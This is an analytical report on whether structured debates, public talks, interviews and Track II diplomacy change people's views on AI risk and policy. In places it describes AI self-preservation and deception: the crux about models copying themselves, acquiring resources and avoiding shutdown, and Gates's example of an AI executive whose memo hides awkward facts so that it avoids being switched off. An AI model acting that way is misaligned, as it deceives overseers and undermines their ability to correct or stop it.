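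The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, when GPT-4 was also out, the organisers asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and they mostly didn't. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and lowered it to between 20 and 25 after reading the results. He still thought the sceptics' arguments were poor, and changed his estimate only because so many people with good track records disagreed with him.

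Those records turned out to be a weak guide. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than domain experts. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems later achieved, and domain experts had given 24.6 per cent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

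Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the worried experts and the sceptics were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risk. So the results don't show that the worried experts deserve more trust on extinction, and a sceptic and a worried expert still have no agreed way to decide which of them should defer to the other.

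### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more time for each. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a structured project in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had given good reasons for it. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to forecast above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

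The central question for all participants was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks, and participants could be paid for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for ways to settle the disagreement, and Kelman's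 workshops include much the same step. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By comparison, a two-and-a-half-day workshop allows about 20 hours of discussion at eight hours a day.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
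| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast solely to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised one. The median concerned participant's estimate was 250 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 170 times at the end.

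### Why the fall from 25 to 20 per cent may not be due to argument

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants why their forecasts had changed. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts pointed to events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them cut a forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because this greater concern made a slowdown of AI research seem more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and one gave no reason.

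Even here, the effects of news and argument are hard to separate. One of the three who cited policy, whose forecast fell from 21 per cent to 18, said the change came from thinking more deeply about regulation, which the project may well have prompted. Nobody surveyed similar safety researchers who took no part, so it is impossible to tell how much of the five-point fall came from the debate.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. At the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned were satisfied with the sceptics, though three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. With 22 hand-picked people, "moderate"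 seems right. They didn't test how well each side could state the other's case at the start, so it's unclear how much the project taught participants about their opponents.

Scholars in adversarial collaborations in other fields report more change in beliefs. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34 per cent said they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". Some of these scholars had run studies together that showed under what conditions each side's idea held. Participants in the AI project could only argue or agree on what evidence to wait for, because no study can show in advance what AI will do by 2100.

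### Cruxes

Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and ranked them by how much the answer would change a participant's forecast on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions.

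In one illustration, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will drop to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7. Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, average out at her present one:

(0.20 × 6.2) + (0.80 × 29.7) = 25.0

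They have to. If she expected to be less worried on average in 2030, she should already be less worried now. What she can expect is to move, by 18.8 points downwards with a 20 per cent chance or by 4.7 points upwards with an 80 per cent chance. The average size of the move is 7.5 points:

(0.20 × 18.8) + (0.80 × 4.7) = 7.5

Such a question is only about 5 per cent as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The median concerned participant's best question was about that informative, and the median sceptic's best was nearly 10 per cent.

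The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect any debate to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1. For a rise to 5 per cent, the limit is a one-in-fifty chance. A sceptic should therefore expect to hold roughly the same view after a dialogue, and an organiser who expects otherwise is assuming that the sceptic is wrong.

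The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants under aliases. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If the testers find these abilities, Yael rises to 30.5 per cent and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4 and the gap narrows to about 19. The pair's combined estimate of the chance that testers find the abilities is roughly 22 per cent, which makes the plain weighted average of the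 two gaps 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the expected gap at 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent from the original gap.

The best question that 22 people found in eight weeks was expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement for a typical pair, mostly because the concerned side would worry less after years without bad news. If the testers found the abilities, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they thought such a finding very unlikely.

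For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would say they had halved their estimates. News about the alignment researchers would not have moved the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that good new evidence had appeared. This fits Kelman and Kaye's view that influence works through people with standing in their own community. If the same holds in diplomacy, one Chinese participant who comes to support an incident channel and says so in Beijing may do more than a dozen Americans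 arguing for it in Singapore.

Sceptics also said that demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. Many distrust long chains of reasoning about the future because any step can fail. The concerned participants thought there was little else to go on, because the technology has no precedent. A test result or an incident report may therefore persuade a sceptical delegate more than an hour of argument about what goals a superintelligent system would have. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had described, so it would be worth asking the same 11 people for new forecasts.

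People are not very good at saying what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of attention from policymakers. Participants were also asked how their forecasts would change if AI caused two separate events by 2030 that killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 37 per cent. After about an hour on the same question, the answer was 17 per cent, which is lower than the forecast they started from. Organisers should therefore treat delegates' quick answers about what would persuade them with some caution.

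### Newcomers and specialists at a public talk

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 changed its audience's views more in about an hour than eight weeks had changed the sceptics' views. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after the event, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

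About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. The size of the change depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

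| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. The four groups gave similar estimates at the start, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares see this rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker could have the same effect on an audience that had not yet heard the best replies. The fall in the experts' estimates depends on two people out of ten and may be chance.

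Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's obvious weaknesses. The speaker helped write the study. People who go to hear about a book with that title are unusual, and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. Some may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to, even though the survey was anonymous. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed listeners' views of how much they had known. There was no comparison group, but news is less likely to explain the change than in the 2023 project, because only an hour passed between the two measurements.

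Still, the pattern matches the forecasting projects. People who already know the arguments don't change their views much when they hear them again, and the sceptics of 2023 had already been through a five-month tournament. Delegates to AI dialogues, who by Concordia AI's count are mostly foreign-policy and military experts, probably fall in between. Such an expert may know deterrence well but know very little about why an AI system might resist being shut down, and so could react to a technical briefing much as the newcomers at Harvard did. A computer scientist who has signed several statements on AI risk is unlikely to react that way.

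Nobody knows whether the newcomers kept their new estimates for a month. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly as the evidence changes. The Forecasting Research Institute said in its 2025 follow-up that it was preparing such a panel, with experts predicting AI progress over time. Delphi studies, in which experts usually answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, could also record changes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged information, finance and national security the sectors most vulnerable across most AI risks. This finding is useful for setting a dialogue's agenda, but a researcher would need each expert's answers from every round to learn whether the process changed anyone's mind.

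### How a diplomatic meeting differs

In some ways, participants in the 2023 project could change their minds more easily than people at a diplomatic meeting. They appeared under aliases in the published report, and no ministry had to approve their attendance. A sceptic who went from 0.1 per cent to 5 would have had no colleagues at home accusing him of siding with an adversary. That makes the lack of movement more striking, because fear of the reaction at home can't explain much of it. A Chinese professor or a former American official would have the same intellectual reasons for not changing position, and several political ones as well.

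In other ways the project was a weaker test. Participants never met in person, and Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether time together and a smaller, better-matched group would have achieved more. They also recorded the video calls, which may have made people more guarded. The organisers chose participants for their scepticism or concern, so stubbornness on both sides was likely. Undecided people might change their views more.

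These studies also focused on beliefs about risk. None of the three debates measured whether participants had come to trust the other side's motives, and that trust matters far more between the US and Chinese governments than between superforecasters and safety researchers. In one-to-one interviews with AI researchers, interviewers did ask about the researchers' own next steps, though the answers are self-reports.

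### Agreeing on policy while disagreeing about risk

The most useful finding for policy is a remark by a sceptic in the 2023 project, who saw no reason to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". These figures were close to the two groups' actual forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. Another sceptic called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk", and others objected to being called sceptics because they considered themselves concerned.

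If these sceptics are right, the two sides could have agreed on what to do in the first week and spent the other seven on something else. Whether they are right depends on what a policy costs. Sixty per cent of a world population of eight billion is 4.8 billion people. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save 4.8 million lives on average if the risk is 1 per cent, and 120 million if it is 25:

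0.10 × 0.01 × 4.8 billion = 4.8 million

0.10 × 0.25 × 4.8 billion = 120 million

An emergency channel for AI incidents costs very little next to either 4.8 million or 120 million lives, so a sceptic and a worried expert should both want one if they think it would work. But a worldwide halt to AI research lasting many years would delay new medicines and keep many people poorer than they need be. Someone could reasonably accept those harms to save 120 million lives but not to save 4.8 million, so people considering a policy like that can't avoid the argument about risk.

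The project's forecasts support the same conclusion. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe with and without an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030. The median concerned participant gave 9 per cent with a pause and about 22 per cent without one. The median sceptic gave 0.09 per cent and 0.10 per cent, so by that estimate a pause would barely reduce the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as policy preferences. A forecaster who hears that governments have agreed on a pause may infer that they are taking the danger seriously, or that something alarming has happened, and the forecast would then reflect that inference as well as the effect of the pause itself.

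The gap between the groups also depended on which danger they were discussing. On existential catastrophe, their medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start. On a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, the concerned gave 35 per cent and the sceptics 7.6, a factor of less than five. Over the next thousand years the figures were 40 per cent and 30, because the sceptics expected many of the same disasters to come later. The sceptics were more worried on one question, putting the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4 per cent, against 2 per cent among the concerned. A dialogue about terrorists and AI-designed pathogens might therefore start from much more agreement than one about losing control of AI.

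The Harvard survey offers some support from a larger group. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, so at least 36 per cent backed the priority while giving a lower estimate. After the talk, agreement rose to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

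However, a person can agree that the danger is a priority and still oppose safety tests required by law, or conclude that the country most worried about it should build the technology first. Kestin and Soares did not ask about specific measures, and the two forecasting projects asked participants what governments would do and how it would affect the risk, not what governments should do. A participant could therefore have completely changed their policy position during any of these debates without the results showing it.

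An organiser could learn more by asking delegates before the meeting not only for their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but also for the lowest chance at which they would support a policy such as an incident channel. Suppose the American delegate puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and would support the channel at 0.01 per cent or above, while the Chinese delegate puts the risk at 20 per cent and would support the channel at 1 per cent or above. Both already favour the channel, so they can spend the weekend discussing how to staff it.

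## What participants report about their own change

Few people answer a survey before attending a private meeting about AI, so usually the only way to find out whether it changed them is to ask them afterwards. The most detailed answers come from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. In interviews of up to an hour, Gates set out the case that advanced AI could be dangerous, then contacted most of the researchers again months later.

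### The 2022 interviews

Ninety-two of the researchers had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five were informally recommended. The project page, *Interviews*, calls the 92 "randomly selected", which describes the invitations more accurately than the people who accepted. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors replied, and thought the sample leaned towards friendly people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it probably didn't selectively attract people who were already worried about it.

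Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, AI would reach roughly human ability across the board, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have a reason to avoid being shut down. Gates illustrated the second argument with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. It learns that its plans fail when people switch it off, so it sends them a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward parts.

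Of the 97 participants, 55 accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever called the argument valid. At least 15 people both accepted and rejected the shutdown argument in the same interview. Some may have come to accept it and others may have come to reject it, or they may just have been thinking aloud.

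The transcripts show some people revising a view. Thirty researchers said that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. The analysts checked four of these nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation. Gates had the impression that people new to the question were the most likely to revise their answers, much like the newcomers at Harvard.

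### What remained after five months

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers three yes-or-no questions: whether they gave permission to publish the transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two replied. Gates did not email the other 11, who had given permission before their interviews.

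| Question | Said yes | Answered | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed your mind during the interview? | 24 | 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs? | 42 | 82 | 51% | 43% |
| New actions at work? | 12 | 82 | 15% | 12% |

The last column counts everyone who gave no answer as unchanged, so its percentages are minimums. If all 15 people missing from the follow-up had said yes, 59 per cent would have reported a lasting effect and 28 per cent would have reported new actions. These lower and upper limits account only for missing answers and assume that every yes was accurate.

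The question about changing one's mind has the worst missing-data problem. Gates tended not to ask it of people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated with the interview, and asked it explicitly only in the later interviews. The 41 per cent is therefore too high for the whole group. The follow-up avoided this bias because Gates sent the same email to everyone on the list. But participants were replying to Gates, who had interviewed and paid them and got on well with many of them, and this may have made it easier to write yes than no.

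A yes also doesn't show which way the person's views moved. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the first argument, about 45 per cent reported a lasting effect. Among the other 35, nearly all of whom had rejected it, the figure works out at 60 per cent. Some of that 60 per cent may have been persuaded later, while others may have found better reasons to disagree over the spring. The analysts guessed that unconvinced people had still found the discussion interesting, which doesn't mean they changed their minds.

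Participants' answers on the day of the interview only roughly predicted their answers in July. Those who said then that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, but seven of the 19 who said they had not also reported one. The arguments may have taken time to persuade them, or "lasting effect" may be broad enough that some people agreed to it merely because they remembered the conversation.

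Stated interest predicted action even less well. Thirteen researchers had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. Among those who had said no to alignment work, 28 answered and seven reported a new action. If interest and action were unrelated, a difference this large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time, so it may be chance. Even so, organisers who ask delegates on the last afternoon what they intend to do should not put much weight on the answers.

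Almost all of the 12 people who reported new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. The question allowed only yes or no, so these actions could have been anything from reading a paper to changing a research programme.

The July email asked about lasting effects and new actions at work, but not about policy. A researcher could answer yes to both questions after taking up work on how neural networks reach their outputs, and still have no opinion on whether governments should test models before release. Gates talked about policy with 28 of the 97, mostly when there was time left or the person seemed passionate about it. Eleven of the 28 thought policymakers didn't know enough, and five wanted regulation that would not slow research down. Without a policy question in the email, nobody knows whether any of the 28 later thought differently.

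### Surveys by organisers

Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025 Arkose held calls with 311 of them, lasting 37 minutes on average. Of those who filled in a form straight after the call, 78 per cent said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 per cent filled in the form, so the floor is again much lower:

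0.52 × 0.78 = 0.41, or 41 per cent of everyone called

The people on the calls were also a selected group. Arkose emailed conference authors it thought most likely to benefit, and only 2.3 per cent of the people it contacted responded. The word "accelerated" in the question suits someone who was already moving towards AI safety, so a yes may mean that the person did sooner what they would have done anyway. Arkose itself thought that bringing a professor's involvement forward by one to three months was a great outcome.

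Arkose also had a strong interest in good results. It cited a figure of 79 per cent in an appeal for the $200,000 it needed to survive another year, and it later closed for lack of money. It sent a further form six months after each call and reported that people had taken a variety of concrete actions, but it did not publish its full analysis, and it later cited privacy as a reason for not sharing individual successes. None of this makes the figures wrong. But the groups that run dialogues between countries also depend on donors, and if they ever publish surveys like this, readers will need to know how many participants answered and who wrote the questions.

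Retrospective questions can also pick up a change that a survey of beliefs would miss. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that 31 of the 89 people who completed both surveys became more confident in their estimate of the risk and seven became less confident. Average confidence rose even among people whose estimates did not change, so someone in that group could truthfully say the evening had affected them.

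Other organisers have collected testimonials. The Curve, a conference on advanced AI, had 350 attendees in 2025, including company staff, policy advisers, trade unionists and safety researchers. The organisers later asked a few of them for reflections, and Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* contains eight. Several describe seeing another camp differently. Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, came away thinking safety researchers in the Bay Area and people on the hard right shared enough worries to form a coalition. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, concluded that people who fear AI and people who welcome it often start from the same facts and favour similar remedies, such as transparency.

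None of the eight mentions giving up a policy they had supported or backing one they had opposed. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, came closest. She had heard dozens of ideas for protecting students' privacy and safety that her union had not considered, and hoped to build them into its training and policy. That would affect the union's policy, but it would add to her position rather than reverse it. The organisers chose these eight people, so their accounts can't show how common any of this was among the other 342. The Curve was also less private than a diplomatic dialogue, since the organisers put recordings of the talks online.

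### Former negotiators and Track II participants

Kimmel's September 2026 poll comes closer to policy, because he asked which AI risks the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. But he polled only seven former US officials, all contacts from his time as a diplomat, and six "Track II / AI safety participants", some known to him and others referred. In a group of six, one person who rates a topic 5 instead of 2 raises the average by half a point on a five-point scale. Asking about twelve topics doesn't make up for the small sample, because the same 13 people rated all of them, and a hopeful person is likely to be hopeful about most.

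Four topics ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: the use of current or near-future models to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and renewing talks on nuclear risk. The two groups differed mainly on feasibility, about which Track II participants were more hopeful.

Dialogue may make participants more optimistic, or people who are already optimistic may join dialogues. In the first case, a participant's ratings should rise between the first round and the fifth. In the second, they should be high before the first round and change little afterward. Kimmel polled each person once and doesn't report how many dialogues each had attended. His label for the second group could also include people whose main connection is to AI safety work.

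Selection probably accounts for most of the gap. In a 2023 project, researchers measured beliefs before and after long debates about AI risk, and people with settled views hardly changed their minds. A dialogue gives participants far fewer hours of argument. The comparison is imperfect because those debates were about danger and Kimmel asked about diplomacy, where a few good meetings might teach people more.

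Experience in government matters too, and some dialogue participants have it. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, both former US officials, have worked on the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua for seven years. They discussed it in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), where Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. He is still committed to the unofficial talks. If he had taken part in Kimmel's poll, he might have rated government talks as less feasible when badly prepared and more feasible after proper groundwork, a difference that a single feasibility score would have hidden.

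Hass also said he had learned over the seven years that progress is "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. This is a change in his own expectations. It is also a reason for caution about surveys, because a participant who fills in a form after a meeting that seemed unproductive could give quite different answers a year later.

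### What participants say they learned about the other side

Participants in US–China dialogues who speak publicly mostly describe what they have learned about the other country. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told KPBS that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI" in the meetings she attends. The talks she joined in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 had reinforced her view that the two countries have a lot of common ground. The talks had an effect, but she seems to have already leaned that way before she went.

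Scott Kennedy, who has taken part in the economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes a more modest claim. He said the talks provide "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and likely reactions in different scenarios. They can make policy circles more aware of the other side's red lines and how it makes decisions. Participants can learn this without becoming friendlier to the other side. An American who learns which chip controls anger Beijing most might advise Washington to drop them, or to keep them as leverage. Kennedy also thinks the talks need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership, though they can gain time and lay groundwork.

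Edelman thought it significant to hear the Chinese side say that technology moves faster than government, a complaint Americans have made for years, to the point of cliché. He did not present this as a sign of growing trust. He said the Brookings dialogue has always rested on mutual interest, and that the two governments still do not trust each other on these issues.

Another participant, who has joined several Track II exchanges, writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the two sides clearly understand "AI safety" very differently. Kimmel makes a similar point about official language. When President Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may have meant protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as much as protecting users.

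Both impressions could be accurate. Chinese and American experts may share a feeling of vulnerability and still fear different things. KPBS's reporter found that the American side worries more about cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Chinese side more about political stability and making its own hardware. A participant who hears the word "safety" all weekend may supply her own meaning, go home sincerely believing that the other side shares her concern, and tell an interviewer so. She would then understand the other side less well than before, and asking her whether she had learned something could not detect this. Kelman's rule that each side must restate the other's concerns until the speakers are satisfied would be a better check. An organiser could have each American write down what a Chinese counterpart means by "AI safety" and let the counterpart correct it.

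Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in talks on military AI, is unusual in reporting a change in his Chinese counterparts. He told KPBS that they see their country as the underdog in AI, but that for the first time he was hearing them say the subject was too important not to discuss, even though China had not reached parity in some areas. He also credits such talks with preparing the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, though that is a separate claim about what governments did.

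The Chinese experts' new position, as Shanahan described it, is close to a change in policy preference, since it concerns whether to hold talks at all. But the account is second-hand, because the four participants whom KPBS's reporter quoted by name were all American. The Chinese experts may have had reasons that Shanahan could not see. They may have become more worried as models improved, their ministry may have decided that talks were now useful and let them say so, or Beijing may have begun sending different people.

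## Studies of unofficial talks on nuclear weapons and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Historians of older dialogues can sometimes find out why the other side's attitude changed, because some governments have opened their Cold War files. Americans who notice that their Chinese counterparts have become readier to talk about AI cannot see the internal records that might explain why. Researchers have also had decades to question participants in unofficial Israeli–Palestinian talks. These studies are less favourable than the organisers' own accounts, though a few private meetings clearly did influence policy.

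### Oslo and the question of credit

The clearest case is the 1993 Oslo Accord between Israel and the PLO. As Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) recount in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, it began as unofficial meetings, sponsored by Norway, between Israeli academics and people linked to the PLO. Those meetings became the negotiation, which explains how their ideas reached officials.

Many other Israelis and Palestinians had met unofficially before 1993, but what those meetings contributed is harder to determine. Kelman argued that his workshops prepared people to negotiate productively, supplied information and ideas, and made both societies more open to a new relationship. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for these claims. He thinks Israel negotiated mainly for strategic reasons, including the continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War, and the fall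 of the Soviet Union.

Rouhana does allow the meetings a smaller role. Members of the Israeli left and the Labor Party had attended hundreds of them, and when the government decided to negotiate, it could draw on people who already favoured the idea. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, because there is no comparable case without the meetings. Rouhana also points out that European institutions and others paid for talks on this conflict for years, and doubts that other conflicts could attract as much attention.

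In the Oslo talks, a small group drafted an agreement in secret. Some scholars think this secrecy harmed the process because nobody prepared the Israeli and Palestinian publics to accept the text. Çuhadar and Dayton want more evidence before they accept this argument, because projects for ordinary Israelis and Palestinians were also widespread after 1993.

### Seventy-nine projects

Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects held between 1992 and 2004, and asked pioneers of the field to check the list. They sorted the projects by type of participant and by aim. Outcome projects were meant to produce ideas for a political agreement or a joint product, such as a water management plan. Relationship projects were meant to build trust and understanding.

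| Participants | Relationship projects | Outcome projects |
|---|---|---|
| Grassroots, such as young people | 27 | 1 |
| Elite, such as academics and policymakers | 13 | 38 |

These aims roughly match exchanging perceptions and drafting recommendations, although building trust goes further than learning how the other side sees a problem. Organisers usually pursued the two aims with different people, so the aims seldom competed for time in the same meeting. About three-quarters of the elite projects aimed for an outcome, and all but one of the grassroots projects aimed to build relationships.

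As a result of this division, most organisers of grassroots projects had no plan for spreading the effects beyond the participants. They hoped to contribute to peace in general but could not explain how a better relationship between two groups of teenagers would do so. A few had a plan, including one organiser who worked with teachers to reach their students through the curriculum.

The timing of the projects also matters. Çuhadar and Dayton counted 28 outcome projects in the period between Oslo and the second Palestinian uprising, which broke out in 2000, and nine in the years after it. They counted 14 relationship projects in each period. But the earlier period lasted about seven years and the later one about four, so the yearly rates changed more than the totals suggest:

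Outcome projects: 28 ÷ 7 = 4 a year, then 9 ÷ 4 = about 2 a year

Relationship projects: 14 ÷ 7 = 2 a year, then 14 ÷ 4 = about 3.5 a year

The figures are approximate because the chart they come from has five more outcome projects than the table of aims and participants. Still, organisers seem to draft when there is an official negotiation to draft for. Drafting projects would therefore be closer to agreements than relationship projects, even if none of them had influenced a negotiator.

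### What organisers believe about transfer

Çuhadar and Dayton also questioned 39 organisers, 19 in long interviews and the rest in two workshops. They asked how each project was supposed to change the conflict and what the organiser had done to spread its results.

Organizers who worked with elites most often relied on choosing the right participants, usually a mix of politically influential people and experts. Some also sent documents to decision-makers, lobbied, brought in foreigners who had leverage, or tried to make the group a standing advisory body. But most had only a vague idea of how participants would influence anyone after going home, and showed little interest in how official decisions are made.

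The organisers also disagreed about whom to invite. One wanted only members of the elite, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third thought journalists were the most effective. Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that organisers' beliefs about what helps transfer have not been validated. The same caution applies to the handbook advice that Guest and colleagues passed on for AI dialogues, because its popularity among organisers is weak evidence that it is sound.

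Funding also shaped what the projects did. Of the 39 organisers, 35 named psychological causes of the conflict, such as distrust and prejudice, and eight named the imbalance of power or the Israeli occupation. Yet some who stressed the occupation ran projects on prejudice. Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that some kinds of work may be easier to fund, and that unofficial meetings can do little about an occupation. AI dialogues could likewise drift towards subjects that foundations like and delegates can discuss politely.

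Nearly half of the organisers worried that their meetings kept drawing the same people, who already favoured peace. Several thought they would have a wider effect only if they invited people with more extreme views. Few organisers coordinated with other projects, partly because they were competing for the same donors.

### Water and Jerusalem

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compares four unofficial dialogue projects on water and on Jerusalem, and traces their effects on the official negotiations. The projects relied mainly on influential participants and affected the negotiating process more than its outcome.

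A participant's account can easily blur the distinction between process and outcome. An adviser who has spent three weekends discussing Jerusalem with Palestinians knows which words will cause offence and which demands are serious. If he later joins the Israeli delegation, that knowledge may make the talks go more smoothly, and he can truthfully say that the dialogue helped, even if neither side gives up anything it would otherwise have kept.

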